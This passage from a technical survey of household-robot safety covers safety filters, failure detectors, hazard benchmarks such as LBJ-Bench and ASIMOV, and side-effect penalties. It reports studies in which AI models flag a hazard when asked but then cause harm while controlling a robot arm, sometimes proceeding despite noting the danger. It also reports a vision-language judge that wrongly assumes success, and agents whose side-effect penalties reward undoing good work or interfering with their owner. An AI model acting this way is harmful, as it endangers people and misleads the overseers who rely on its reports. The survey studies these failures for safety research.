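The proof for SARA shield shows that contact stays within the chosen limits if a list of assumptions holds. It does not show that a robot is safe in a real kitchen. The proof is still useful because engineers can test each assumption separately, for example by measuring how late the cameras are and how far the arm strays from its path, without testing every movement the policy might make. If someone is hurt, investigators can check the same assumptions.

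Learned filters can address harms that nobody has written an equation for, but their errors are harder to trace. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter has no formal guarantee of safety, because the world model, the failure classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong.

Statistical methods can provide a weaker guarantee. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses conformal calibration, which sets a filter's threshold using recorded unsafe actions left out of its training. The filter then accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most δ. This requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded examples, so a 1% limit needs 99. If the policy proposed one unsafe action an hour, a robot with that limit could still carry out one every 100 hours on average. Reducing this to one every million hours would require at least 999,999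 examples.

The guarantee also holds only if new hazards are statistically similar to the recorded ones, so recordings of Skittles bags would not justify it for bags of M&M's. It limits only how many unsafe actions the filter accepts, so a filter that blocked every action, including safe ones, would satisfy it.

Mootz and colleagues show why some unnecessary refusals are unavoidable. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. If 100 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the filter must refuse at least those 100 to block every unsafe action in the data. A more detailed filter can separate some of these safe actions from the unsafe ones, unless the world model has discarded the information that distinguishes them. In a simulated navigation task, a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels refused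 fewer safe actions than two designs that used the world model's own latent states.

A home robot could use both kinds of filter. The learned one would check for spills and toppling objects first, and any replacement movement it produced would then have to pass a geometric check like SARA shield's. That order prevents an error in the learned filter from overriding the protection against hitting people. The geometric check runs on a computer that can fail, so the robot also needs the separate stopping functions and force limits described earlier.

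## Detecting and recovering from a failing task

A robot can move safely while its task is failing. If the gripper closes beside a cup instead of around it, nothing triggers a safety filter, and the arm may move to the cupboard empty and open the gripper above the shelf. *SAFE* (2025) shows two VLAs in simulation missing the grasp and then continuing to the placing movement.

A learned policy usually has no separate check on whether its last step worked, and it has learned mostly from successful demonstrations. In those demonstrations a closed gripper nearly always held something, which probably explains why some policies go on to the placing step even when the gripper has closed on nothing. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reports that other policies repeat a failed movement endlessly.

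Some policies can recover from mishaps. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues pulled a half-folded towel away from a robot. The robot sometimes still finished folding it because its training data included a few such recoveries. Nobody can demonstrate a recovery from every mishap, so an unsupervised robot also needs a failure detector, software that monitors a task and raises an alarm if the robot is failing.

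### What a detector can measure

An unfamiliar camera image is one warning sign, since policies are less reliable in scenes unlike their training data. But the robot may still work well when the unfamiliar thing is, for example, a new tablecloth.

Contradictory plans are another sign of failure. Many VLAs plan a short series of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan moves the hand left and the next moves it right, the policy may be failing. A detector can also use the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes when turning images into movements. Other detectors predict the results of the next movements, or use a vision-language model to check whether the task has succeeded.

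Most detectors combine such signals into a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more successful runs. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. A detector that always or never raises an alarm scores 50%.

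### Learning from successful runs only

Examples of failures are hard to collect because failures vary so much. When Xu and colleagues had a simulated robot try to put a square part on a peg, the same policy dropped the part early, dropped it late, placed it at various angles or never picked it up. Staging failures with knives and hot pans would also be dangerous. Xu and colleagues therefore developed FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that learns only from successful runs.

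Its most reliable score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful runs into noise with a known, bell-shaped distribution. If the network turns an observation into the noise Z, the score is |Z|², the sum of the squares of Z's components. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce noise far from zero, and so a high score.

The researchers tested several scores on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages are somewhat optimistic because someone deploying the detector would have to choose a score in advance. The alarms often came at a recognisable moment, such as when the part slipped from the gripper or a hammer fell as one arm passed it to the other.

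Each check took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds. STAC, an earlier method that compares 256 sampled plans at each step, took 1.45 seconds, long enough for a falling glass to hit the floor.

### How past successes set the threshold

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs, which limits false alarms. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their safety filter in a similar way, but with unsafe actions. Suppose a developer records a robot's highest score in each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 95th lowest. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the new ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

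Scores also change during a normal run, for example when the gripper touches something. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that varies with time:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h(t)

Here μ(t) is the average score of successful runs at time t, and h(t) is a margin. The margin must be wide enough to keep false alarms rare over a whole run, not just at each moment. If a successful run had a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent moments, 99.4% of successful runs would trigger at least one. Real scores change gradually, so the effect is smaller but still matters. When *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold separately for each moment, the balanced accuracy of its image-based detector fell from 74% to 62% in one simulated test.

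This method does not limit how many failures the detector misses. The threshold also depends on what the developer counts as a success. If in some calibration runs the pan reached the sink but a knife slid off it, the detector may treat a sliding knife as normal.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new run could just as well have been one of the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues broke this assumption in one task by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it, and in the other by replacing the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds from the original conditions, most of the scores they tested became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Many of those successful runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis.

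Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a household cannot supply dozens of them for every new towel. A change can also hide a failure rather than cause false alarms. For example, a frozen camera keeps sending a familiar image, so a detector that looks only for unfamiliar images could miss it.

### Reading the policy's internal features

SAFE detects failures using the features in the last layer of a vision-language-action model (VLA). In experiments, these features moved into the same region when runs failed, even in different tasks. In one simulated run, they entered this "failure zone" when the robot dropped a pot. SAFE trains a network with one or two layers on both successful and failed runs to turn the features into a failure score.

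For a robot that accepts any instruction, it matters that a failure detector works on unfamiliar tasks, because developers cannot train a detector for every task. *SAFE* reports that its detector averaged 78% in simulation on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 74% for the best competing method. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. The detector also did best on recordings from a real Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks. It adds less than a millisecond to each of the policy's calculations.

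SAFE's training data show only whether a run failed, not when, so the detector learns to give high scores throughout a failed run. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp counts as part of the failure. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two training rules. The highest score in a failed run must exceed the highest in a successful one, and within a failed run the scores must be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The resulting detector's balanced accuracy was up to 11.7 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier detector trained on labelled runs.

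VLA-FAIL needs no failed runs. It combines two alarms, the first of which measures how unusual the policy's features are:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f stands for the current features, μ for their average in the training data, and Σ for how they normally vary together. The second alarm measures how much the hand's position differs between consecutive plans, relative to the distance the hand is about to cover, because the same error matters more in a short, precise movement. A difference of 2 centimetres gives a score of 0.1 if the planned movement covers 20 centimetres, but 0.5 if it covers 4.

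A policy may change its plan once for a good reason, so VLA-FAIL averages the disagreement over time. Each new value counts for 10% and the previous average for 90%. If the disagreement jumps and stays high, the average takes seven plans to rise by about half of the jump. The feature alarm needs no averaging and usually reacts sooner. It also did better when a policy repeated the same movement in a loop, since such plans can agree perfectly.

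Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs on six real tasks, including stacking blocks and opening drawers, with about 80 runs for each pairing of VLA and task. It added 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes and 3 to the 136 the other policy takes. Neither of its two alarms was reliable on every task by itself, but together they were among the three best methods on nearly all of them. VLA-FAIL can still miss a policy that confidently stops halfway or ignores the instruction, because both the features and the plans may then look normal. The researchers warn against relying on it alone for safety around people.

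### Predicting the result of the next movement

Current images may still look normal when the robot's next movement is about to knock over a plate, so ReAP estimates both present and future risk. An image detector trained on successful and failed runs estimates the present risk. For the future risk, a predictor uses the current image features and the planned movement to predict the image features up to ten control steps ahead. The detector's last stage then rates these predicted features in the same way as those from a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk is too high.

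To check whether the predictor used the planned movement, the researchers replaced that movement with one from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

Liu and colleagues also tested ReAP on a real two-armed robot controlled by π0.5, with 40 test runs per task. They ran other detectors on the same recordings, which allows an unusually direct comparison of balanced accuracy:

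| Detector | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61.3% | 72.1% | 54.6% | 157 ms |
| FAIL-Detect's noise score | 65.0% | 89.3% | 63.2% | 10 ms |
| SAFE | 68.8% | 89.2% | 68.1% | under 1 ms |
| ReAP | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 14 ms |

ReAP's time covers only its predictor. Its image detector takes another 10 milliseconds but can run without waiting for the policy. The small differences on the plate task mean little because the policy succeeded in 75% of attempts, so the 40 runs probably included only about ten failures. Missing one more failure would lower balanced accuracy by 5 percentage points.

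For an unsupervised robot, the timing of a warning matters as much as its accuracy. In simulated tests with two policies, ReAP's alarms came on average 8% of the run's length before the failure began for one policy and 5% before for the other. SAFE's alarms came on average 5% and 2% after the failure began. These averages exclude missed failures, and they are approximate because the researchers used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began.

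ReAP also performs poorly on new tasks. When the researchers trained it on seven of ten simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy on the other three was only 68%, even though they had set the thresholds using successful runs of those three. A home robot will often encounter tasks and objects that are missing from its detector's training data.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can judge whether a robot has succeeded at a new task from just the instruction and a recording, without special training. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliable such judgements are by asking 13 models to assess 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally, whereas many earlier tests relied on staged ones.

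The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%, so it misjudged roughly one attempt in four. It dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general ones, and each scored below the model it was built from.

One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But about 80% of the runs in its original test were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample of 60 runs from the same source, RoboFAC-7B labelled 58 as failures.

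The models did well when they could judge the result by which object had moved. They did badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks of this kind. Homes have many similar cases, such as a plug not fully in its socket or a lid that only rests on its jar. Touch might reveal what the camera misses. Four of the sources include force or sound recordings, but FailBench gave the models only images and text.

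Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of one of the best models, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it tended to assume success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, which stays empty, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside. The model's reasoning was longer for wrong answers than for right ones, so more reasoning did not seem to help.

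Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. It corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote among the three best models gave a similar improvement at three times the cost.

This bias makes it risky to use a vision-language model to check a fast detector's alarms. If the model overrides a correct alarm, the robot carries on with a failing task. The model is also slow. Park and colleagues found that their detector was more than 2,000 times faster than one monitor that used such a model, and more accurate.

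### Alarms in a working day

Suppose a robot does 200 tasks a day and fails at 3% of them. Its failure detector misses 10% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of the successful tasks. On an average day, six tasks fail and the detector misses 0.6 of them. It also raises 9.7 false alarms over the 194 successful tasks, so nearly two thirds of its roughly 15 daily alarms are false. Over a year, about 220 failures go unnoticed. Most would be trivial, such as a sock left on the floor, but one might be dangerous, such as a pan left on a lit stove.

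The next table applies measured rates to the same 200 tasks. The VLA-FAIL rows use rates from real robots, with a limit of 5% for each of its two alarms. The ReAP rows use rates from simulation, with a limit of 15% for each part.

| Detector and test | Failures caught | False alarms | Needless alarms per day | Unnoticed failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 9.7 | 0.6 |
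| VLA-FAIL, drawers, X-VLA policy | 96% | 7% | 14 | 0.2 |
| VLA-FAIL, drawers, π0.5 policy | 69% | 33% | 64 | 1.9 |
| VLA-FAIL, blocks, X-VLA policy | 52% | 0% | 0 | 2.9 |
| ReAP, π0 policy | 85% | 3% | 6 | 0.9 |
| ReAP, OpenVLA policy | 83% | 28% | 54 | 1.0 |

A detector that is useful with one policy can be nearly useless with another, even when both handle the same drawers. Its average accuracy is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to leave a particular robot unsupervised.

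The false-alarm rate can also far exceed the chosen limit. A detector that combines two alarms with a limit of 5% each may interrupt up to 10% of successful runs. Seligmann and colleagues also set each threshold from only 20 successful runs. With a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest score among those 20, so one unusually high-scoring run can raise it enough to make the detector miss many failures. If none of the 20 has a high score, the threshold is too low. Even if conditions don't change, about one in eight sets of 20 runs would give a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 10%.

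Requiring both alarms to agree reduces false alarms but misses more failures. In ReAP's test with OpenVLA, this rule would have cut false alarms from 21 to 6 in 75 successful runs, and detected failures from 62 to 41 out of 75.

As failures become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If the policy improved until only 0.3% of tasks failed, the same detector as in the first example would still raise about ten false alarms a day but only one correct alarm every two days. The first response to an alarm should therefore cause little disruption. For example, the robot could pause, if it can do so safely, and look again from another angle.

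### Trying again, going back or giving up

The simplest way to recover from a failed grasp is to retry. If each attempt works 90% of the time and attempts are independent, the robot will succeed within two attempts 99% of the time. But attempts are often not independent. If the object and the camera have not moved, the policy receives almost the same image and may make the same mistake. The robot should therefore change something before it retries, such as its viewpoint or the side it approaches from, and stop after a fixed number of attempts.

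In the example of 200 tasks, the detector detects 5.4 of the six daily failures. If recovery works in 70% of those cases, 1.6 still fail. Adding the 0.6 that the detector missed gives about 2.2 failed tasks a day. The robot also responds to 9.7 false alarms a day. If one in ten of those responses spoils a task that was going well, this adds about one failure a day, so a poor recovery routine can cancel much of the detector's benefit.

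A robot can also go back to an earlier step. If it drops a spoon on the way to the drawer, it has to find and grasp the spoon again before it can place it. CycleVLA, a 2026 system that Seligmann and colleagues cite, goes back when a vision-language model detects that the task is failing. The robot must then check the scene again, because reversing the arm does not undo changes to the objects, such as a cracked egg.

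Another method is to compare several possible movements before making one. Liu and colleagues describe FOREWARN, which predicts the outcome of each candidate and uses a vision-language model to evaluate them. This could prevent a failure instead of repairing it, but it takes more computing time. Generating ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and a related policy 2.2 times slower, according to *SAFE*, not counting the time needed to predict the outcomes. A good choice also depends on accurate predictions, and if every candidate is bad, the robot needs the option of doing nothing.

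An early alarm gives the robot a chance to recover, but the detector experiments do not show how often the robot would succeed. ReAP's alarms did not change the robot's movements, and Seligmann and colleagues leave automatic recovery to future work.

Retrying can also make the damage worse. Pushing a jammed drawer again may break it, a second grasp may shatter a cracked glass, and wiping spilled oil with the wrong cloth spreads it across the floor. A robot with a frozen camera should not retry until the picture is live again, because in the simulations described earlier such a robot often pressed hard on objects. Even an ordinary retry carries some risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking a glass, the chance over five attempts is almost 5%.

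A cautious robot would retry only if it can see the object, the object is intact, nothing has spilled and the force on the gripper is normal. It could usually retry after failing to grasp a plastic cup, but not after dropping a knife with someone nearby. If the conditions are not met, or it has used all its permitted attempts, the robot should give up, put itself and whatever it is holding into a safe state, and ask a person for help if one is available.

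## Recognising everyday hazards and avoiding lasting damage

A robot can cause serious harm without hitting anyone or dropping anything. It may put bleach next to the salad, lay a tea towel on a hob that is still hot, or bring a care home resident another resident's pills. Rachman and colleagues imagine someone asking a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. A robot that takes this too literally could run a scalding bath.

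The protections described so far would miss most of these harms. A force limit applies when the robot presses on a person, but the robot touches nobody when it puts down a towel. SARA shield calculates where the arm and the person could go, but does not account for what is in the bottle. A failure detector might count the delivered pills as a success. Learned filters can prevent spills, but only ones similar to those in their training data. The danger comes from facts about the objects and people involved, such as the hob being hot or the pills belonging to someone else. The harm may also occur an hour later, when the robot is in another room.

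### Tests that ask questions

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models recognise such dangers. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues introduced the first in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used image-generation software to add hazards to ordinary pictures of homes and offices, and a language model to turn hospital injury reports into questions. The tested models had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable in a given situation, and the best set-up agreed with human judgement 84.3% of the time.

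*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images that come with a rule about the robot's own limits. The three best models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. Judging how a proposed action would change the risk was harder, and the best score was 74%.

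GPT-5 was 40% less accurate at recognising risks in videos than in text, and Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate. In another test, models received an image and a rule, such as a maximum load, and had to point to the objects that the robot could handle. Even the best model pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when a robot could have prevented an injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds, almost twice the time a glass takes to fall from a table.

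A newer Google model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it follows safety rules and detects people better than its predecessor and other leading models. Google released it with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada (2026) in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, this benchmark tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

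### Tests that require action

A model that answers questions correctly may still act unsafely when it controls an arm. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, measured this difference with LBJ-Bench, a set of 91 hazardous scenes on a simulated table. They took the hazards from housing and product safety standards and from surveys of home insurance claims. In one scene, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should decline them. The simulator records harm if the dangerous situation occurs, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner.

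The researchers tested 12 general vision-language models, which controlled the arm through simple commands such as "pick" and "place". They also showed the same models the same scenes and instructions and asked only whether there was a safety risk. The table gives results for six of the models:

| Model | Called the task risky when asked | Refused when in control | Failed for other reasons | Caused harm |
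|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm because it could hardly do the tasks. Among the more capable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised about as many risks as GPT-6 Astra when asked, but caused harm far more often.

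Poisoning was the worst category. The robot had to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. The models refused in 6.7% of these runs and caused harm in 61.1%. They mentioned the hazard in only 7.8%, perhaps because putting down a closed bottle looks harmless.

The models also caused harm more often when only the image revealed the danger (49.7% of runs) than when the original instruction described something plainly dangerous (25.2%). *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) gives another example of a hidden danger, in which a robot must turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk, but the instruction gives it no reason to look at the desk.

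*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a real two-armed robot. Four of its five tasks sound ordinary. In one, the robot must put a can on a burner, but the can contains compressed air and could explode. In another, it must pour two containers labelled "ammonia" and "Clorox bleach" into one cup, which produces toxic gas.

Seven models refused 73% of written requests for instructions for doing these things. They refused 84% of requests for a plan when they were told that they controlled a robot, but 19% when they moved a simulated gripper. Six of the models then controlled the real gripper and refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of those six also controlled the real arm's joints directly and refused in 41% of 252 trials.

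Better cameras alone would probably not close this gap. In the simulation, refusals stayed at 18% when the researchers told the models what every object was. On the real robot, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 pouring trials and still tried to pour in 18 of them. None of the 174 real runs in which a model agreed to heat the can mentions pressure, explosion or flammability.

Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,224 harmful runs by cause, using what the models had written while acting. In 48.7%, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 26.2%, it described them correctly but showed no sign of recognising the danger, and in 8.7% it described them incorrectly. In the other 16.3%, it recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 wrote of "staying clear of the baby" while placing medicine beside the baby, which reduced the risk of the arm hitting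 the baby but not the risk of the baby swallowing the pills.

Smaller, faster models are attractive for robots but can be less safe. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models almost always behaved well in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. The small Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the results don't measure how often accidents would happen in real homes. The same is true of LBJ-Bench, where every hazardous scene was also designed to provoke failures.

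VLAs have an even more basic problem because they output only movements and cannot refuse in words. Chang and colleagues counted staying still as a refusal, but seven of the eight VLAs they tested never refused. When they trained π0.5 on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it got better at the tasks, but its harm rate rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A more skilful robot can be more dangerous if its judgement does not also improve.

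### Checking plans against written rules

Models often recognise a risk when asked about it, so a developer can have a model check for risks before the robot acts. In the method of Sermanet and colleagues, the model receives written rules, a camera image and the proposed instruction. It then decides whether the instruction breaks a rule and, if so, names the rule and suggests an alternative. In their example, the model rejects an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on, citing a rule about fire hazards, and suggests turning off the stove first.

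People can read and correct such rules, which is much harder with a neural network. But the rules need exceptions, since a robot shouldn't handle a knife near a toddler but needs one to cut bread. So after a model generated rules from images of undesirable situations, it amended them automatically. For one set of rules, the amendments raised agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

Separate checks have also worked in tests where the robot acts. *LEASH* (2026) combines safety gates with a written safety policy that all parts of the system share. In 92 simulated and 13 real tasks, it reduced the harm rate of every planning model tested without lowering task success. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) presents a rule-checking planner that blocked every unsafe request in a 70-case test, while an earlier method, RoboGuard, let through 10%.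 The planner also completed all 40 harmless instructions in a separate test. Even with no errors in 70 cases, however, its true error rate could be as high as about 4%.

False refusals matter because a robot that rejects ordinary requests is of little use, and its owner may turn the safety check off. Chang and colleagues asked their models about risk only in hazardous scenes, so the high scores in the table do not measure how often the models would object to harmless tasks.

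A check also takes time, and a small model that runs quickly on the robot may not be accurate enough. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes models trained specifically to check robot plans. The version with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) identified the hazard correctly in 6.6% of cases, and the version with 4 billion did so in 23.4%.

An easier remedy is to add a reminder to the model's standing instructions. When Chang and colleagues added a sentence saying that the people and animals in the images were living beings, refusals rose from 27.3% to 36.6% and harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. This gain is useful but far from sufficient. Malicious instructions can defeat safeguards that exist only in the model, so a robot also needs protections that no instruction can change.

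### Training that penalises unsafe acts

Developers can also train the policy itself to behave safely. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty from the policy's reward whenever the robot does something unsafe. The robot learns to accept some breakage in exchange for finishing faster if the penalty is too small, and learns to do nothing if it is too large.

*SafeVLA*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour and adjusts the penalty during training. The policy has to solve a constrained problem:

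maximise J_r(θ) subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J_r is the average reward for completing tasks, J_c is the average cost of unsafe events in a run, and b is the highest cost that the developer accepts. Training turns this into

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over θ of [ J_r(θ) − λ (J_c(θ) − b) ]

The number λ sets how heavily training penalises unsafe behaviour. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it, so that training then gives more weight to the task.

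The researchers trained and tested the policy in simulated homes where a mobile robot had to find and fetch objects. Unsafe events, such as collisions and disturbing fragile or dangerous things, added to a cost score. The policy's total cost was about 84% lower than that of the best earlier method, and its task success was slightly higher.

This is a large improvement, but it limits only the average damage. If b is 1, a policy that causes no damage in 99 runs and damage of 100 in the hundredth still satisfies the constraint. Training also reduces only the harms that somebody has chosen to count, so a robot cannot learn to keep bleach away from a salad if its simulator does not count putting them together as a harm.

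LBJ-Bench suggests that such gaps matter. One of the VLAs it tested was a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety on data containing no refusals. This version caused harm in 20.9% of hazardous runs, compared with 19.0% for the standard version.

Training on explicit limits helps planning models too. Jindal and colleagues trained one on 200 images, each with a rule about the robot's limits. The model learned to list every object in the image, mark whether each one satisfied the rule, and only then answer. It broke fewer rules than any other model they compared, although the test images were generated the same way as the training images.

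### Banning objects and places

A manufacturer can remove the need for some judgements by preventing the robot from handling certain things. A robot that never touches medicine cannot give it to the wrong person. If a household needs help with pills, a locked dispenser that opens only for the right person is safer than a robot that chooses between bottles.

It is easier to keep a robot away from certain places than from certain objects, because the fixed position limits described earlier can keep its hand away from the hob and out of the medicine cupboard. On a mobile robot, these limits also depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's position in the room, so a lock on the cupboard is safer still.

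To enforce a ban on knives, a robot has to recognise every knife, including one under a napkin. But in tests by Sun and colleagues, two models described a baby doll as "a white bag-like object" or a bag of food. A list of permitted objects is therefore safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the robot then leaves alone anything it does not recognise. However, it will also ignore many harmless things until someone adds them to the list.

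Robots also need more than an AI model to stop safely for people. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". This ability can therefore only supplement the protective stops described earlier.

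### The vase in the way

No list of rules will cover everything a robot could break. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it has no reason to go around a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to do the same for lamps, laptops and everything else in the room.

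Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. Penalising every change would not work, because moving the box is also a change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalise the loss of options instead. Their measure compares the actual state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing:

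d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ over x of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

N is the number of possible states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the robot can get from s to another state x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the robot can reach x from s and 0 if it can't. The robot's score is its reward minus β × d, where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six. Without a penalty, the direct route scores 6 and the detour 4, so the robot breaks the vase. Now suppose the vase is whole in half of all possible states. Breaking it makes those states unreachable, so d is 0.5. With β = 10, the direct route scores 6 − 5 = 1, so the robot takes the detour without anyone having to mention the vase.

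Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) introduced in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measures the robot's ability to pursue other goals. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

Q_i(s, a) is how well the robot could still achieve an additional goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward.

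Suppose the additional goals are placing the vase on a shelf, worth 8 points, and reaching the door, worth 2. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second unchanged, so the penalty is 8, or 0.8 after dividing by 10. With λ = 5, the direct route scores 6 − 4 = 2, which is again worse than the detour. Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated additional goals made their simulated agents avoid side effects, probably because destroying things affects many goals at once.

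Unlike the form of relative reachability described above, this penalty also applies when an action increases what the robot could achieve, so it discourages the robot from gaining abilities it does not need for its task.

### Objections to side-effect penalties

Both methods depend on the baseline. If the robot compares the present with the state at the start, it receives a penalty for changes that people make, so it has a reason to stop its owner from eating the last slice of cake.

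Comparing the present with a world in which the robot had never acted avoids this but can give the robot a reason to undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the robot can reduce its penalty for departing from that world by putting the vase back.

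Their solution, which attainable utility preservation also uses, compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. However, this baseline can miss harm that takes time to develop. If a burner is already lit, it will stay lit when the robot does nothing, so the robot gets no penalty for walking away. The method therefore has to predict the fire and penalise the robot when it lights the burner.

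People want some irreversible changes, such as cooking an egg or throwing away rotten food. The formulas penalise these changes because they remove options, and do not distinguish them from breaking a vase. A penalty large enough to stop the robot breaking things also makes it useless in the kitchen. The formulas also ignore what an object is worth to its owner, so an heirloom may count the same as a jam jar.

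The opposite error, giving a harmful action too small a penalty, is more dangerous. A robot that puts medicine beside a child can pick it up again a second later, so the action appears fully reversible. The penalty is therefore close to zero unless the robot can predict what the child will do.

Calculating the penalty is also difficult. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, and even the simple wall example in the section on safety filters has 10,000 states and therefore 100 million pairs. Attainable utility preservation scales better. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) needed only one randomly generated goal to calculate the penalty in SafeLife, a game-like world of changing patterns on a grid. But the grid has no friction, hidden objects or half-full glasses, and neither method appears to have controlled a physical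 robot arm. For now, both methods are more useful for thinking about damage than as reliable protection against it.

### Practical limits on damage

Designers can preserve a robot's options without calculating a penalty. They can separate the actions it can undo from those it cannot, and have it do the reversible ones first. A robot that clears a desk could stack the papers in a tray and leave the shredding for later. If it has mistaken a contract for waste paper, the owner can still retrieve it from the tray.

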